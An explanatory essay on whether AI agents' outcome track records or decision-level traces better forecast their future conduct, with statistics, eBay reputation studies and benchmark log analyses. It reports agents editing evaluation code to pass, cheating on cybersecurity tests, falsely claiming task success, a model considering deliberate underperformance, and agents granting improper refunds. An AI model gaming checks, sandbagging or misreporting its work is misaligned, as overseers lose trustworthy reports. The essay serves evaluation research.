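# Track records and decision-level traces as predictors of an AI agent's future conduct

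## What is being compared, and how a forecast is judged

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that can plan and act towards a goal with little human input. Firms use agents to write software and deal with customers, and some agents can move money. A firm that runs an agent has to decide whether a person should review its actions before they take effect. Review takes time and adds to the wage bill, but without it the firm pays for the agent's mistakes. The decision depends on a forecast of how the agent will act in cases that have not come up yet. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Stickland, 2026) similarly treats trust in AI generally as dependent on how well a user can anticipate what a model will do with new inputs.

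The firm has two main kinds of evidence for its forecast. One is how the agent's past work turned out. The other is the log of what the agent did at each step along the way. They can point in opposite directions for the same agent, so it matters which of them predicts better, and when. (A model's own description of its habits is a poor substitute for either, as Zhao, Gao and colleagues found in *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026).)

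### The two records

An agent combines a language model with a scaffold, which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, define as the surrounding tools, prompts and feedback loops. The scaffold also includes memory and control code. A version is one fixed combination of model, scaffold and settings, so swapping the model or rewriting a single instruction in the prompt makes a new version. Every count and every log comes from a particular version, which is a problem when the firm wants to predict how the next one will behave.

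A track record is a count of the successes, failures, incidents and ratings from an agent's past work. Someone other than the agent has to do the counting, because the agent's own reports can be wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) deals with "false success", where the agent reports in its closing message that it finished the task, but the database shows that it didn't.

A decision-level trace is the step-by-step log of what an agent saw, reasoned, did and received back during one run. Zhao and colleagues define a step as a single model output, including its reasoning, message and tool calls (commands sent to outside software). Runs range from a handful of steps to thousands. The short trace below comes from *LedgerAgent* (2026), a paper on keeping customer-service agents within company policy. In it, a customer wants to return a $989.70 tablet and get a refund to a Mastercard.

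| Step | What the agent did | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up the customer by name and zip code | A matching account |
| 2 | Read the account and its four orders | The tablet had arrived, and the customer had paid for it with a gift card |
| 3 | Offered a refund to the Mastercard and asked for confirmation | The customer agreed |
| 4 | Sent the refund command with the Mastercard as destination | A policy check in the scaffold blocked it, because refunds must go to the original payment method or a gift card on file |
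| 5 | Explained the rule to the customer | The customer grumbled and accepted the gift card |
| 6 | Sent the command again with the gift card as destination | The return went through |
| **Outcome** | | **Score: 1.0** |

A track record keeps only this run's score, which is 1.0, the maximum. The trace also records that the agent tried to send almost a thousand dollars to the wrong place and that control code stopped the transfer. Without that check, the run might have ended differently, a risk that the score does not show.

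A behavioural measurement is a score computed from traces, such as how often an agent skips a required check. A program can compute some of these scores by searching the log for a missing command. Others require judgement, such as whether the agent described company policy correctly, and researchers often use a second language model to make those judgements. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, rechecked 150 such judgements by hand and confirmed 134. Behavioural measurements therefore contain some error, separate from any error in the forecasts based on them.

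### Outcomes or decisions, summaries or records

Track records describe outcomes and traces describe decisions, but either can be summarized in a score or read as individual records. A firm can read the reports on its failed refunds one at a time, and it can reduce ten thousand traces to a single percentage. The difference between outcomes and decisions is easy to confuse with the difference between summaries and individual records, because track records usually come as rates and traces as files to read.

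*Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) sets out the mathematics. An agent working through a stream of tasks produces trajectories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and each possible trajectory has some probability:

P(trajectory) = P(task) × P(first observation | task) × the product over all steps of [P(action | history) × P(response | history, action)]

The success rate and the frequency of any given action both summarize this distribution. Only one factor, the probability of an action given the history so far, is a property of the agent. The others describe which tasks come in and how the world responds. If the tasks change, both numbers can change even though the agent's version stays the same. This is called distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which someone observed an agent and those in which it will act. Averaging decisions instead of outcomes does not automatically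 protect against it.

Including decisions in the average can change which model ranks higher. Cao and colleagues ran three models on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Mistral-Large-3 succeeded on 68% of the retail tasks and Kimi-K2-Thinking on 61%. When they counted a success only if the run also passed six checks on conduct, including whether the agent followed policy and reported data correctly, Mistral fell to 16% and Kimi to 27%. All four figures are plain averages, so a finer level of detail does not explain the reversal. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), who built the benchmark, had acknowledged in *τ-bench* that an agent can earn full marks after issuing a return that the customer never explicitly confirmed.

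Individual records keep the order and context that an average loses. From a rate of skipped checks alone, the firm cannot tell whether the skips cluster on large sums or on customers who shout. Kasumba, Barbour and Ho (2026), in *Early Prediction of Future Behavioral Strategy from Process Traces*, describe a similar loss in a cleaning game, where people who have made about the same progress may work through one area at a time or switch between areas.

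A trace does not always determine the outcome, either. *Divergent Paths* (2026) reports an experiment on AgentClinic, a benchmark in which agents gather evidence about simulated patients, then make a diagnosis. The experimenters held the gathered evidence fixed and resampled the final diagnosis 2,000 times per agent. The diagnosis usually stayed right or stayed wrong. For weaker agents, though, it was about as likely to be right as wrong in a substantial minority of runs, and even the most careful reading of the earlier steps could not have predicted the result in those runs.

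### Scoring a forecast

Predictive validity is how well a score taken now agrees with conduct observed later. Researchers often report it as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two lists rise and fall together. Suppose a forecaster expects four agents to break a rule in 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% of cases, and they go on to break it in 3%, 6%, 9% and 12%. The correlation is 1, the highest possible, even though every actual rate is three times the forecast. The forecasts are good enough for picking the best of the four agents, but a firm that tolerates a rate of at most 2% would wrongly let the first two act alone, since their actual rates are 3% and 6%.

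Real forecasts show the same split. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, estimated how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT. Their method, deployment simulation, replayed real past conversations with the new model in place of the old one. Using real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because this recognition may change its behavior. Across 60 comparisons, the forecast and later rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Individual forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the later rate, but the worst one for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21.

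Calibration is agreement between forecast rates and the rates that later occur. In the standard example, given in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), an agent should succeed on 80% of the tasks on which it reports 80% confidence. If a forecaster gives each of 200 refunds a 10% chance of error, about 20 should go wrong, and 50 errors would mean poor calibration. A forecaster can be well calibrated overall and still give no help in telling a careful agent from a careless one, for example by quoting the base rate for every agent, which is how often an event occurs across all relevant cases.

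Log loss penalizes both faults, and confident errors especially heavily. For each case, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a wrongful refund at 10% and another at 0.1%. If the refund is wrongful, the first forecaster's loss is −ln(0.1) = 2.30 and the second's is −ln(0.001) = 6.91. If it is not, their losses are 0.105 and 0.001. The bolder forecast can therefore reduce the loss by only about 0.1 but can increase it by 4.6. A forecast of exactly zero gives an infinite loss if the event occurs, and a clean record never proves a rate of zero, so Williams and colleagues add half an event to each count. No events in 1,000 cases then becomes a forecast of 0.5/1,001, or about 0.05%.

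For N cases with K events, a forecast rate p has a total log loss of −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]. With 10 events in 1,000 cases, the loss is 56.0 for a forecast of 1%, 70.1 for 0.1%, and 127.3 for 10%. The correct rate has the lowest loss, but the tenfold overestimate has a much higher loss than the tenfold underestimate. A firm that fears theft more than needless review would prefer the overestimate, so it needs to look at the direction and size of the errors as well as the total loss.

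A firm that already has one kind of evidence will also want to know how much the other would improve its forecast. This improvement is called incremental validity. A skip rate that correlates well with later harm has no incremental validity if it only repeats information already in the track record.

### Why a measurement must first agree with itself

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same agent agree. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, takes from psychological testing the rule that the correlation between a measure and whatever it should predict cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. Because part of the variation in the scores is noise, which doesn't predict conduct, a reliability of 0.40 limits the correlation to √0.40 ≈ 0.63, even if the tendency behind the scores fully determines later conduct and the later records contain no errors.

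Zhao and colleagues tested their behavioural measurements by randomly splitting each model's runs on a task into two halves and correlating the averages of the two halves. Because each half holds only half the data, they corrected the correlation r to 2r/(1 + r). They kept measurements with a corrected correlation of at least 0.7, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.54.

Outcomes also vary between attempts at the same task. In the τ-bench runs of Cao and colleagues, the model GPT-5 succeeded in 79% of attempts at retail tasks, but it succeeded on all four attempts at only 58% of the tasks. One success on a task is therefore weak evidence about the next attempt at it. Lin also warns that a finding of reliability applies only to the model version tested.

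### Three things to forecast

"Future conduct" covers at least three targets, and evidence that helps predict one may not help predict another. Ordinary task success is the easiest target, because every case produces a result and the results accumulate quickly.

The rate of known misconduct is harder to forecast because someone has to define the misconduct first, and it may be rare. In one example, a model used its browser as a calculator and acted as if it had run a search. This happened about 35 times per 100,000 responses, a rate that Williams and colleagues underestimated by a factor of 21.

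A forecast may also concern rare severe harm. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, with most failures benign and some catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score from the probability of a violation and its expected severity, but they keep it out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. Counting failures is also inadequate here, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Forecasters therefore look for precursors, which are recorded actions that are not themselves harmful but after which harm is more likely.

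### The refund agent

In a hypothetical case, a firm uses an agent to handle refund requests under a policy like the retail rules in *τ²-Bench* (2025), the successor to τ-bench. Those rules require the agent to confirm the customer's identity at the start, by email address or by name and zip code, even if the customer has already given a user ID. Version A of the agent has been in use for some time, and Version B is its proposed replacement.

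| | Cases handled | Identity checks skipped | Wrongful refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 3,000 | 120 | 6 |
| Version B (trial) | 300 | 24 | 0 |

Version A had skipped the check in all six cases where it wrongly issued a refund. These refunds represent the rare harm, although a real firm's worst case would be rarer and more expensive.

The firm wants to know whether version B can be allowed to act without review. B has a cleaner outcome record than version A, though 300 cases without a wrongful refund are weaker evidence than they seem. Its decisions look worse than A's. Skipping the check was clearly a precursor to wrongful refunds in version A, but that may not be true of B, which is a different combination of model, scaffold and settings. B's trial cases also may not resemble customers' future requests. And because B has not yet issued a wrongful refund, there are no failures from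 which to learn whether its skipped checks are as dangerous as A's.

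## The case for relying on the track record

The simplest way to forecast wrongful refunds is to count past ones. Version A made six in 3,000 cases, and each cost the firm money. This count directly measures what the firm is worried about. A skipped identity check costs nothing unless something goes wrong afterwards, so anyone using the skip rate as a forecast has to show that skipping leads to losses.

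Counting outcomes also requires no theory of why the agent acts as it does. Someone who reads traces has to decide which steps matter. A firm that looks only for skipped identity checks will miss an agent that checks every identity and then misreads the date of purchase. A count of wrongful refunds includes both kinds of error, along with any that nobody at the firm has thought of. In the formula for trajectories, the rate of wrongful refunds is the total probability of all the trajectories that end in one. Counting outcomes estimates this total directly, without estimating any of the factors. With enough cases, the estimate is accurate for any agent, as long as new cases come from the same stream as the old ones.

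The tablet return in *LedgerAgent* gives this view some support. Someone reading the trace would probably mark the agent down for attempting the refund that the policy check blocked. But the check is part of the version, so it will also apply to the next customer. For a firm that deploys the whole system, the score of 1.0 may be a better predictor of future conduct than the trace.

Finally, an agent that could lose its good track record has a reason to behave well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), which proposes a framework for handing tasks to agents, treats reputation as both a predictive signal and an incentive. These are separate claims, and the predictive one takes priority here.

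### From a count to a forecast

A raw count predicts poorly when there are few cases, as version B's count of zero shows. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) addresses this problem for online traders with a standard result from probability theory.

Let p be the chance that a case ends in a wrongful refund. Before any evidence comes in, the model treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After r wrongful refunds and s proper ones, the plausibility of each value is proportional to pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. This is a Beta distribution with parameters α = r + 1 and β = s + 1, so each new case simply adds 1 to one of the two parameters. The forecast for the next case is the mean of the distribution:

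expected rate = α / (α + β) = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

With no cases, the forecast is 1/2. It falls to 1/3 after one proper refund and to 1/12 after ten. For version A, the forecast is 7/3,002, or about 0.23%, slightly above the raw rate of 0.20%. The distribution also shows how uncertain the forecast is. For version A, 95% of the probability lies between roughly 0.1% and 0.4%.

For version B, the same formula gives 1/302, or about 0.33%. B therefore gets a worse forecast than A despite its clean record, because the uniform prior starts from an expected error rate of 50% and 300 cases are not enough to outweigh that. The firm could choose a more sensible prior. If it starts B off with the equivalent of 500 cases at A's raw rate (one wrongful refund and 499 proper ones), the forecast falls to 1/800, or about 0.13%. But this assumes that B resembles A, which is exactly what the firm does not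 know. (Williams and colleagues used the previous model's rates in a similar way, as a rival forecast to their own.)

Jøsang and Ismail also allowed for agents that change. Their forgetting factor, λ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the old evidence each time a new outcome arrives:

r ← λr + (1 if the new refund is wrongful, otherwise 0)

The count s follows the same rule for proper refunds. If λ is 1, all cases count equally, and if λ is 0, only the latest case counts. Take a seller who receives 25 good ratings and then 25 bad ones. With λ = 1, the model predicts that 50% of the seller's future sales will go well. With λ = 0.9, it predicts 14%, much closer to the seller's recent ratings.

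However, forgetting limits how low the forecast error rate can go. The remembered evidence, r + s, can never exceed 1/(1 − λ) cases. With λ = 0.999 that is 1,000 cases, so even an agent that never makes a mistake will have a forecast error rate of at least 1/1,002, or about 0.1%. This minimum rises as the model forgets faster, so a firm cannot use one score both to notice sudden changes and to confirm that a serious error is very rare.

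### A reputation score for AI agents

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, adapted the Beta model to AI agents. Their platform, Cairn, which they described in September 2026, lets an agent look up ratings of a tool, a data source or another agent before using it, and add a rating afterwards. A rating has a score s, from 0 for harmful to 1 for flawless, and a weight w of up to 1. A rater who inspected a tool without using it would give a weight of 0.5. Here α stands for good results:

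α ← α + ws  and  β ← β + w(1 − s)

Between ratings, the evidence decays with time rather than with the number of cases. Its half-life is three days, so after t days the platform reduces α to 1 + (α − 1) × 2^(−t/3) and adjusts β in the same way.

Cairn then applies shrinkage, which pulls scores based on little evidence towards a neutral 0.5. If n is the evidence that remains (α + β − 2), the platform computes a confidence c = n/(n + 3) and reports

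score = c × α/(α + β) + (1 − c) × 0.5

A new agent that receives a single rating of zero has a mean of 1/3 and a confidence of 1/4, so its score drops only from 0.5 to 0.458. One hostile or mistaken rater therefore can't lower its score much. An agent that nobody has rated also scores 0.5, but with zero confidence, so users can distinguish it from an agent that many raters have found mediocre.

The three-day half-life makes sense for a public data service that might break at any moment, but less sense for the refund agent. If all 3,000 of version A's cases counted in full on the day it stopped work, thirty days later they would together weigh less than three fresh cases. The customers may change, but a version is fixed by definition, so the firm would be discarding most of what it knows about an agent that has not changed.

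Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in simulations, averaging over 100 runs with slightly stronger shrinkage. Some simulated agents gave correct answers with a fixed probability, and their final scores came within 0.017 of their true accuracy on average. Others answered correctly for a while and then switched to wrong answers, and the platform caught 95% of them within the simulated period. The scores held up when a minority of raters were dishonest, but collapsed as their share approached half.

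These results show that the arithmetic recovers a stable success rate from mostly honest reports. The simulated agents had stable success rates by design, so the results are not evidence that real agents have them.

When the simulated agents chose partners at random, the platform identified persistent liars almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00 (F1 combines the share of flagged agents that are liars with the share of liars flagged). When the agents refused to deal with any agent below a minimum score and confidence, F1 fell to 0.07. Nobody used the low-rated agents any more, so the platform stopped receiving the ratings that would have exposed the liars among them. Similarly, in *The Confidence Game* (2026), a mathematical model of delegation to AI agents, a user who does a task herself learns nothing about how the agent would have done it. A track record grows only while people let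 the agent work, and the tasks they hand over may not resemble the ones they keep.

### What eBay's ratings predicted

Online markets used track records long before AI agents existed. On eBay, buyers usually pay strangers before the goods arrive. For a long time, their main protection was the seller's public score, which was the number of users who had left positive feedback minus the number who had left negative feedback.

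Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, ran the first randomized experiment on such a score in a real market. They worked with a vintage postcard dealer who had a score above 2,000 and only one negative comment. The dealer made up matched pairs of lots and sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his established name and the other under one of seven new identities. Over twelve weeks and 198 usable pairs, he sold 63% of the lots listed under the established name and 56% of those listed under the new ones. With unsold lots taken into account, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for lots under the established name. Some of that premium may have come from returning customers, since buyers who had already left him feedback were more common among the bidders on those lots.

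The premium shows that buyers trusted the record, but it cannot show that they were right to. The study had the same dealer pack and post every lot, so a better record did not mean better service.

A footnote in the same paper provides better evidence on prediction, using eBay sales made on one day in February 1999. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no earlier complaints, 0.71% of sales led to negative or neutral feedback (21 of 2,948). Among similar sellers with exactly one earlier complaint, the rate was three and a half times as high, at 2.50% (7 of 280). Among sellers with at least 500 positive ratings, one earlier complaint made no detectable difference. The two groups had 352 and 306 sales, and none led to negative or neutral feedback.

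The Beta model predicts this, since a single failure shifts the forecast much more after ten cases than after a thousand. But in a second experiment with 35 matched pairs, Resnick and colleagues gave some of the new identities one or two negative comments and found no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. They suspected that most buyers looked only at the overall score, which had barely moved. So an outcome record can contain a useful warning that its users overlook, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

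### Inflated ratings and silent buyers

The footnote uses feedback to predict feedback, a weakness that affects most track records. If buyers tend not to report bad experiences, both the forecast and the test of it will be too optimistic. Resnick and colleagues noted that sellers received negative feedback only 1% of the time and that about half of buyers left no feedback. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) reports that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one.

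Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 5% of one seller's sales go wrong and 20% of another's do. Happy buyers leave a rating 60% of the time and unhappy buyers only 10%. Out of 1,000 sales each, the better seller gets 570 positive ratings and 5 negative ones, and the worse seller gets 480 and 20. Both public records look excellent, at 99% and 96% positive, even though the second seller's sales go wrong four times as often.

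As a remedy, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis proposed in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* (2015) dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, including unrated ones, so that a buyer's silence counts against the seller. In the example, the sellers would then score 57% and 48%. On eBay, this measure varied considerably between sellers whose published percentages were nearly the same. It also predicted conduct, since buyers who dealt with low-scoring sellers had more bad experiences and were more likely to leave eBay.

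Masterov, Mayer and Tadelis, in *Canary in the e-Commerce Coal Mine* (2015), looked for bad outcomes in the messages that buyers send to sellers after paying. They took 773,283 purchases from June 2011 and searched the messages for words such as "damaged" and "annoyed". They counted a purchase as a poor experience if the buyer reported a missing or misdescribed item, tried to reverse the payment, or left a low rating.

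| Messages after payment | Share of purchases with a poor experience |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Neutral only | 13% |
| At least one negative | More than a third |

These figures help detect trouble but don't forecast it, because the message and the complaint concern the same purchase. To make a forecast, Masterov and colleagues calculated the share of each seller's sales in the previous year that had led to a negative message. A seller one standard deviation worse than average on this measure was about 1.6 percentage points more likely to cause a poor experience in the next sale, against a base rate of 5.3%. Their model already included Nosko and Tadelis's measure, so the messages improved the prediction beyond what that measure provided. The improvement was modest, and in their introduction they called the message measure a less robust predictor of later poor experiences than of buyers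 leaving the site.

A complaint is still a report of how a sale turned out, so the study improves the track record rather than replacing it with evidence of how sellers work. It also suggests that, even if ratings are inflated, a firm can collect data on outcomes without asking anyone for a rating.

For the refund agent, this means checking the accounts. Customers whom the agent wrongly refuses will complain, but customers who receive money they were not owed have good reason to keep quiet. If the firm found version A's six wrongful refunds through an audit that catches only half of them, the real number is about twelve and the forecast should roughly double. Auditing a few hundred randomly chosen cases would let the firm estimate how many wrongful refunds it misses.

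Public ratings of AI agents currently fall far short of this. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined ERC-8004, a system that records the identities and ratings of AI agents on public blockchains. It had collected more than 150,000 pieces of feedback by May 2026. The numbers were not comparable, because one reviewer could record an agent's uptime and another its success rate. Little of the feedback came with proof that the reviewer had used the agent.

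Popularity is no substitute for a track record either. Chard and colleagues had a language model grade three comments from each of the 5,000 most active commenters on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The grades barely correlated with the agents' "karma" points from other users (r = 0.02). Median karma was 117 for agents with low grades and 116 for agents with high ones. The grades are an imperfect measure of trustworthiness because they came from a model reading comments, but a second model gave similar grades (r = 0.85).

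It still makes sense to count outcomes that someone has checked, but a track record of unverified ratings deserves much less weight than the same number of audited cases.

### Hard cases and luck

Even a complete and honest record can mislead if some cases are harder than others. *AgentReputation* (2026), a proposal for rating agents that write software, warns that a single score mixes up different kinds of work, such as debugging and security auditing. It also criticizes systems that give a superficial automated check the same weight as an expert's review. *Intelligent AI Delegation* points out that an agent that can choose its work may make its record more misleading by accepting only low-risk tasks.

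The usual reply is to keep separate records. Suppose that 300 of version A's cases involved orders paid for with two different cards, and that four of the six wrongful refunds came from these. The error rate is then 1.33% for split payments and 0.07% for the other 2,700 cases. If the firm expects half of next month's cases to involve split payments, it can reweight the two rates:

0.5 × 1.33% + 0.5 × 0.07% = 0.70%

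That is three and a half times version A's overall rate, although the agent has not changed. The adjustment uses only outcomes and a description of the cases, so a supporter of track records can make it without reading any traces.

But dividing the record this way only works for differences that the firm has recorded, and each division leaves fewer cases per group. The rate for split payments now depends on four events. *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) proposes a compromise in which each agent has a separate score for each skill, and its results on other skills count a little toward that score. Their weight has to stay small, because beyond a certain point increasing it adds little accuracy and makes it easier for an agent to use a good record in one skill to gain trust in another.

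Luck is harder to remove. An agent with a true error rate of 0.2% will make six wrongful refunds in 3,000 cases on average, but about 15% of the time it will make three or fewer, and about 15% of the time nine or more. Two identical agents could easily have records that differ by a factor of two or three, and a firm that promoted one and dropped the other would be responding to luck.

More cases make the estimate of a failure rate more precise, but slowly. The typical relative error in a count of K failures is about 1/√K, so it is 41% for six failures and 10% for a hundred. To reach a hundred failures at the same failure rate, version A would have to handle 50,000 cases. For common outcomes, such as whether a customer's problem was solved, a busy agent reaches that precision within weeks. The case for relying on track records is strongest for these outcomes and weaker for the failures that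 a firm fears most.

### A record as an incentive

In a survey of reputation systems, Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) said the main purpose of a score is to help people decide whom to deal with. They called the incentive for good behavior a "natural side effect". The two functions can conflict because incentives work by changing conduct, and forecasts based on past results are most accurate when conduct stays the same.

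Until 2008, eBay sellers could retaliate against a critical buyer by leaving negative feedback in return. eBay ended this that year, so buyers could criticize sellers honestly with less risk. *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard* (Klein, Lambertz and Stahl, 2013) measured the effect using a separate set of detailed ratings that eBay had left unchanged and that sellers could not trace to individual buyers. Buyers became more satisfied, especially with sellers who had been poorly rated, and sellers did not leave the market in greater numbers, so the existing sellers had apparently improved.

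Saeedi and colleagues gave the incentive less credit, attributing 49–77% of the improvement in quality to bad sellers losing their place in the market and the rest to greater effort. The two findings are compatible if many of the worse sellers stayed on eBay but sold less. In either case, the record improved the market partly by steering buyers away from worse sellers, which requires only that it predict well.

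In a later version of their study, Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) added that sellers with poor ratings improved after the change strengthened their incentives, but still had worse ratings than other sellers. A forecast based on the old ratings would therefore have ranked sellers mostly correctly but been too pessimistic about the worst ones.

Whether the incentive argument carries over to AI agents depends on who loses when the record gets worse. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models an agent that earns more as its reputation grows, but can at any point take the money entrusted to it and start again with a damaged reputation. In a simplified version, let G be the gain from cheating once, D the income lost in every later period, and δ the value today of a dollar earned one period from now. If the loss is permanent, honesty pays when

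G < δD / (1 − δ)

With D = $100 a day and δ = 0.99, the future loss is worth $9,900, so stealing $5,000 doesn't pay. With δ = 0.95, the loss is worth only $1,900, so stealing pays. Stealing also pays in more cases if the reputation recovers quickly or the cheat can return under a new name.

Unlike a human seller, Version A of the refund agent does not have D to lose, at least in any obvious sense. It receives no income, it may have no access to its own record, and it carries no information from one case to the next unless the scaffold gives it a memory. A developer could put the record into the agent's instructions or reward good ratings during training, and either might change how the agent acts, but the effect would depend on how the model responds to the instructions or on exactly what the training rewarded. *AgentReputation* warns that agents may learn to pursue approval instead of competence.

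The argument is much stronger for the company that sells the agent, which loses customers when the agent fails, can foresee this, and can pay for better testing. But the seller usually responds by releasing a new version. The incentive therefore gives the firm a reason to trust the seller, but it also makes the old version's record less relevant to the agent the firm will use. The firm could instead ask how often the seller's new versions have turned out at least as safe as the ones they replaced. That is also a track record, but it grows more slowly than the agent's because it gains one case per release rather than one per refund.

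## The case for measuring individual decisions

A track record gains one outcome per case, but the trace of the same case may contain dozens of decisions that a firm can score. For example, the count of Version A's 120 skipped identity checks has a typical relative error of 9%, compared with 41% for the count of its six wrongful refunds.

This matters more for version B. An agent as error-prone as A would get through B's 300 cases without a wrongful refund about 55% of the time, so B's clean record could easily be luck. But B skipped the check in 8% of cases and A in 4%, a gap of about two and a half standard errors, which luck would rarely produce. If the two versions had similar customers, the firm can conclude that B is less careful about checking identity, though not yet that B will lose more money.

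The same outcome can come from sound work or from a shortcut. Suppose one refund agent checks every order and another approves every request. As long as every customer is owed a refund, both have perfect records. Once dishonest customers turn up, the agent that approves everything starts to lose money, and no one could have predicted this from its record.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that every model in one of its analyses tried to cheat in some cybersecurity tests. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less than weaker ones, so a model's general ability is a poor guide to how often it will try to cheat.

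Supporters of trace measurement argue that how an agent reached a result helps predict what it will do when conditions change. However, most of the available evidence concerns runs that have already finished.

### From a log to a rate

Researchers call this work log analysis, which Kirgis and colleagues define as the systematic tracking and analysis of an agent's inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are everything the agent has before it acts, such as the task, the company's policy, the tools and any standing instructions. The execution is what the trace records step by step. The outputs include the final answer and the grader's instructions and verdict, because graders also make mistakes.

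Kirgis and colleagues give four principles for turning such a log into evidence. They start with what the evaluator is looking for, because that determines which errors matter most. An evaluator looking for cases where an agent deleted a database should worry mainly about missing one, since a person can quickly dismiss a few false alarms. An evaluator testing whether a habit is correlated with success has to worry about both missed cases and false alarms, because either can bias the result.

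The evaluator then confirms that the log contains everything needed to judge the decision. This includes the rules the refund agent was given, because nobody can tell whether the agent broke them without seeing them.

The next step is to label the traces. The evaluator starts with a broad question, such as whether the agent was careless, and reads some traces to see what makes the answer unclear. The evaluator then narrows the question to a rubric with definite conditions, such as "the agent sent a refund command before it looked up the customer by email address, or by name and zip code". People or a language model apply the rubric to every trace. To check the labels, a person grades a set of runs that weren't used to write the rubric and that include enough examples with and without the behavior.

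*What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026), a study of coding agents, labels traces with fixed rules rather than a model. The rules always produce the same label for the same trace, which makes versions easier to compare, but they can't detect a behavior that nobody has written a rule for.

Finally, the evaluator turns the labels into rates and compares them with outcomes. Version A skipped a check before all six wrongful refunds, but also in 114 of the other 2,994 cases (3.8%). With more data, the evaluator can estimate how much the chance of success changes with the behavior, allowing for differences between tasks and models. Kirgis and colleagues warn against calling the behavior a cause without an experiment.

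### Repairing a benchmark score

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs and compared their findings with reports from safety organizations. They sorted the problems into three groups.

| Kind of validity | What an outcome score can misstate | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | How capable the agent is | Agents found answers to security challenges in online blogs, or edited the evaluation code so that it reported success. A scoring bug understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on one benchmark by 16%. |
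| External | How useful the agent will be in real work | Software maintainers would not accept half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a test based on real bugs. Pop-ups held back web agents even as their other abilities improved. |
| Safety | How much harm the agent may do | Agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. The model o3 considered underperforming on purpose, then answered honestly. |

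Their main case study is the airline version of τ-bench, in which an agent deals with simulated passengers. They used results from 13 models and reported pass^5, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all five attempts. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. Two language models then judged whether the runs deserved to pass, and the researchers checked each task by hand.

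Half of the 50 tasks were faulty. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated passenger ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Without the faulty tasks, average pass^5 rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the original score understated the agents' success by nearly 50%. Since the two halves are the same size, the average on the faulty tasks must have been 2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6%, which means almost no agent could pass them reliably.

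This is a good reason to read logs, but it doesn't show that decisions predict an agent's conduct better than outcomes do. The log analysis corrected an outcome score, and a supporter of track records would use the corrected score. The search also started from tasks that agents failed, so it was better suited to finding undeserved failures than undeserved passes.

In 13 of the study's 25 sound tasks, the simulated passenger is told to push for an exception to the policy. A language model identified the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. An airline whose real passengers argue more than the simulated ones should therefore expect the two models to perform differently.

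An improper refund is also an outcome, so an airline could in principle have found this difference by keeping a separate record for passengers who argue. But it would have to read the conversations to know which passengers argued. The study did not observe either model in real customer service, so the forecast is untested.

### Coding agents that find the right place

Other researchers have tested whether measurements taken from traces go with success. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, analysed 16,758 runs by seven models in three scaffolds, using a method called TRAJEVAL. Each task was a real software bug with a known fix, the reference patch. The method compares the files an agent opened, the functions it read and the functions it edited with those that the reference patch changed. For each stage, it computes

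recall = relevant items the agent reached / all relevant items

precision = relevant items the agent reached / all items it reached

If the reference patch changes two functions and the agent edits one of them plus three others, its recall is 50% and its precision is 25%.

These scores separate weak models from strong ones fairly well. On SWE-bench Verified with the SWE-Agent scaffold, the small model Qwen3-8B failed to open enough of the relevant files in 41% of its unsuccessful runs, compared with 7% for GPT-5. In 68% of its unsuccessful runs, GPT-5 edited at least half of the right functions but still produced a wrong fix. Once a model is good at finding the right code, measuring where it looked can no longer explain most of its failures.

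Good work can also receive low scores. Kim and colleagues found 106 successful runs, 8.6% of the total, with an edit recall below 0.8. They read ten runs in which recall was zero. Some of these agents had fixed the bug in a different place from the reference patch, and others had completed only part of the reference solution but still passed the tests.

The traces were more informative about why runs failed. In five cases, the agent wrote a patch identical to the reference and later overwrote it. All five patches passed the full set of tests when resubmitted. These runs appear in the track record as ordinary failures, but the traces suggest that a scaffold that saved working edits would have made them succeed. Five cases are too few to say how much such a scaffold would help overall.

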